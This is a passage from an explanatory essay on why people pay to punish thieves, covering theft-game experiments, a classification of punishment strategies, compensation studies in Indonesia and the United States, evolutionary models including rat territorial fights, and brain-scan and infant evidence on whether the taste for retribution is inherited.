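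The low figures in the second column are compatible with a desire for revenge, because revenge was three times as expensive there. Spending 5 cents bought 5 cents of harm instead of 15, and someone who wants revenge, but not at any price, would buy less of it. The players who still punished thieves could not have been trying to close the gap, since they lost as much as the thief did.

Bone and Raihani offer two possible reasons why the 2012 victims took revenge only when they were behind. One is that a fall from $1.10 to $0.90 may feel larger than one from $0.70 to $0.50, because the first digit drops from 1 to 0. The other is that the earlier study recruited people from India as well as the United States. Whatever the reason, two very similar games produced different results, so the desire for revenge at these stakes seems to depend on small details.

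### How many people punish for revenge

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to count the people with each motive. The 2,010 participants, from representative samples in Britain and the United States, each played six versions of the theft game. They decided whether to punish a partner who had stolen £0.20 and whether to punish one who hadn't. In most versions, spending £0.10 removed £0.30 from the partner. In one version it removed only £0.10, in another a computer decided whether the partner stole, and in a third the victim was someone other than the participant.

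Claessens and colleagues defined nine strategies, each with its own pattern of twelve decisions. The table combines the two countries.

| Strategy | When the person punishes | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Never | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | When punishing makes everyone's payoffs more equal | 6.8% |
| Avoid falling behind | When a theft leaves the person with less than the partner | 6.4% |
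| Norm-enforcing | After every deliberate theft, including from a third person | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | After every deliberate theft from the person | 0.7% |
| Revenge | After every theft from the person, even if the computer chose it | 0.5% |
| Competitive or seeking to be ahead | When punishing improves relative position or puts the person ahead | 0.3% |
| Antisocial | Only when the partner did not steal | 0% |
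| No exact match | – | 40.6% |

The extremely low rate of "revenge" here is misleading for our purposes because of how the strategies are labeled. Under the "revenge" strategy, a person punishes even when the computer chose the theft. Someone with a taste for retribution who cares about intentions would not punish in that case and so would fit the "deterrent" pattern, even though nobody can deter anyone in a single anonymous game. Even together, the two strategies account for only 1.3% of people.

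The method also misses people who follow a strategy imperfectly. Someone who slips in 5% of decisions, the rate that Claessens and colleagues assumed in their statistical model, has only a 54% chance of matching their own strategy on all twelve decisions. A more serious problem is that someone who will pay £0.10 to take £0.30 from every thief, but won't pay it to take only £0.10, doesn't match any strategy. Bone and Raihani's results suggest that such people are fairly common. The share with some taste for retribution is therefore probably well above 1.3%. However, egalitarian punishment was also the most likely kind in the statistical model, which allows for slips.

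The large share of participants who never punished is harder to reconcile with a taste as strong as the one in the simulation. If the reward for retaliating had always exceeded the loss from punishing, these people would have paid to punish. Of this group, 72% agreed that they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free, so they may have valued retaliation at less than £0.10. But 38% of all participants doubted that their decisions affected anyone else's money, so they may not have felt robbed.

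### Making the offender repay the victim

In these games, the money a punisher takes from a thief disappears. Outside the laboratory, it can go to the victim, and some researchers think retributive feelings evolved partly for this reason. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) tested the hypothesis that retribution restores a mutually beneficial relationship by compensating the victim and adding a penalty that deters the offender. Its four experiments involved 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia, who have no centralised political authority, and 600 people in the United States.

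Compensation and deterrence call for different penalties. Suppose a thief steals a pig, and victims catch one thief in four. A penalty deters thieves only if it is worth more than four pigs, because a thief expects to pay it only a quarter of the time. Compensation calls for one pig, however many thieves escape. *Why humans punish* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people in both societies wanted offenders to replace what they had taken and pay something extra.

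The agreement between two such different societies makes it less likely that these feelings come from Western courts or schooling. But a victim who receives a pig is materially better off, so wanting repayment doesn't require a taste for retribution. Wanting the extra penalty might require one, if the victim would still demand the penalty when nobody received it.

Victims may also behave differently when they can be compensated. Science News' *Rip-off victims prefer compensation to retribution* describes an experiment by FeldmanHall in which people who had received an unfair share of some money usually chose compensation over punishment. They were quicker to punish someone who had shortchanged another player. In Crockett and colleagues' study, victims punished more than onlookers did, but they had no way to get their money back. Some people who take revenge in laboratory games may therefore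 have preferred compensation.

### How the taste could have evolved

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that the desire for revenge evolved because it deters people from harming the avenger again. They suggest that people keep track of how much others value their welfare. Someone who deliberately does a victim great harm for a small gain shows little regard for them, and retaliation teaches the offender to be more careful. An accident is much weaker evidence of low regard, so it should provoke less revenge. They also propose a separate system for forgiveness, which restrains revenge when the relationship is worth keeping.

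Evidence suggests that the threat of retaliation deters aggression. In a 1977 experiment, men could give electric shocks to someone who had harshly criticised their essays. Those who expected to swap places afterwards gave weaker shocks. When two men argue in the street, the presence of a third person doubles the likelihood of violence, which makes sense if revenge also deters onlookers.

The hidden punishment in Zurich is compatible with this theory because "deterrence" has two meanings here. Crockett and colleagues mean a person's motive, the wish to change an offender's behaviour, while McCullough and colleagues mean the reason revenge evolved. Evolution could have produced deterrence by making it rewarding to harm offenders, and people who find this rewarding would also punish in secret. McCullough and colleagues give the example of people who retaliate against a rude driver they will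 never meet again. They add that the psychology of revenge tracks proxies for lost fitness, such as injury or damage to property, instead of fitness itself.

Punishment could also have evolved to stop rivals from getting ahead. Suppose reproductive success depends on how an individual's payoff compares with the average in its group, and a punisher gives up 1 unit of payoff to reduce a rival's by 3. In a group of three, the average falls by 4/3, so the punisher gains 1/3 relative to it. In a group of ten, the average falls by only 0.4, so the punisher loses 0.6. With these numbers, reducing a rival's payoff benefits the punisher only when very few individuals compete with each other. In those cases, a dislike of falling behind is an accurate guide to fitness, not a bias.

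### Payback in rats

In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman doubts that revenge began with anything as complicated as tracking other people's regard. Only a few species are known to respond differently to deliberate and accidental harm, yet many animals behave in ways that resemble revenge. A male rat that holds a territory attacks intruders even if it has never fought before. If the intruder can't escape, the attacks can continue for almost an hour after the intruder starts acting defensively. By then the intruder has lost, and rats that have lost one fight are more likely to give in during the next. Wiegman argues that further attacks would waste effort if their purpose were deterrence.

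His alternative comes from the war of attrition model, in which two animals want the same resource and the one that persists longer gets it. Suppose the resource is worth 10 units of fitness and both animals lose fitness steadily as they fight. If everyone fights until they have lost 6, a mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every time and gains about 4. If everyone fights until they have lost 12, a mutant that leaves immediately does better by losing nothing, so no fixed limit is stable. The stable strategy is to vary the limit at random, with an average of 10, which makes the expected gain from a contest zero.

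Animals do better if they settle contests by a convention, such as letting the owner keep the resource. Each animal is the owner about half the time, so it expects to gain 5 per contest without a fight. Owners must be willing to fight for the convention to last, because an intruder could take everything from owners that gave up immediately. If owners fight back with the random limits described above, an intruder's expected gain from fighting is zero. Wiegman proposes that payback motives originated as this readiness to fight anyone who breaks the convention. He thinks it benefits the population that follows the convention, but not necessarily the owner that fights.

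The rat evidence makes an ancient origin plausible, but it is weaker evidence against deterrence. Rats in a laboratory cage keep fighting because the intruder can't leave. In the wild, the intruder would usually run away, so selection may have had little opportunity to shape when an attack should stop. Wiegman acknowledges that evolved motives needn't suit their function perfectly.

A simple mechanism can also deter thieves. In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, victims did so with only an inherited reward for punishing, and kept no record of how much a thief valued them. Wiegman's case against complex bookkeeping therefore does not refute this simpler version of the deterrence theory.

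| Explanation | What it predicts | Findings that fit | Findings that fit less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More punishment for deliberate harm, and some misfires where nobody can learn from it | People punish in secret, and punish less when a computer chose the outcome | Many people never punish a thief |
| Compensation | Penalties that cover the victim's loss, and victims who prefer repayment | People in both societies wanted offenders to replace what they took | People pay to destroy a cheat's money |
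| Levelling | Punishment when the punisher is behind, if it narrows the gap | Victims who are behind often buy exactly enough punishment to draw level | Some victims punish when they are ahead, or when the gap stays the same |
| Simple payback | Similar behaviour in other mammals, with little regard for its results | Inexperienced rats attack intruders, and people punish in secret | People consider intentions and prices |

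These explanations can all be partly true. In Wiegman's account, for instance, people pay attention to intentions because other abilities, such as causal learning, later combined with an older motive. Levelling is the weakest as a complete explanation, because someone who wants only equality should never want to punish when doing so can't narrow a gap.

### Whether the taste is inherited or learned

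Brain scans give ambiguous evidence of a reward for retribution. In 2004, de Quervain and colleagues reported activity in the brain's reward circuitry while people punished someone who had violated a norm. Crockett and colleagues note that activity in one part of this circuitry, the striatum, rises with the amount of damage the punishment does. This fits the idea that punishing is pleasant. But the striatum also responds to the prospect of distant rewards, so the activity could reflect the expected benefits of deterrence. It also sometimes responds to unpleasant events.

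Even if the scans did show pleasure, they couldn't show whether it was innate or learned. The same circuitry responds to money, which is a learned reward. A person who had learned from childhood that standing up to bullies brings rewards might show the same activity as a person born with a taste for retribution.

Punishment in one-off games also doesn't show whether a taste for retribution evolved or was learned. Bone and Raihani suggest that people apply a psychology that evolved for repeated dealings to situations where it no longer helps. They cite studies in which people punished cheats less after a cooling-off period, which fits this explanation. But a habit learned in repeated dealings would also carry over into a single game and weaken when people stopped to think.

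Infants have had less time to learn such habits. The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *Bebês observam e julgam atitudes que desaprovam* reports on a study by Yasuhiro Kanakogi and colleagues of eight-month-olds who learned that looking at an object on a screen made a rock crush it. After watching one square-shaped character hurt another, they looked at the attacker more often than before. Kanakogi concludes that humans may have acquired such tendencies through evolution. The result is suggestive, but the babies gave up nothing by looking, and they may have watched the attacker because they were wary of it. They were also onlookers, while the simulated taste for retribution evolved in victims.

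A more direct test would have people punish repeatedly at a loss. If they enjoy punishing only because it has benefited them before, the enjoyment should fade, like the victim's optimistic belief in the theft game, whereas an inherited taste should last. Crockett and colleagues' 54 games weren't long or costly enough to show this, because the men were paid only at the end and for only one game.
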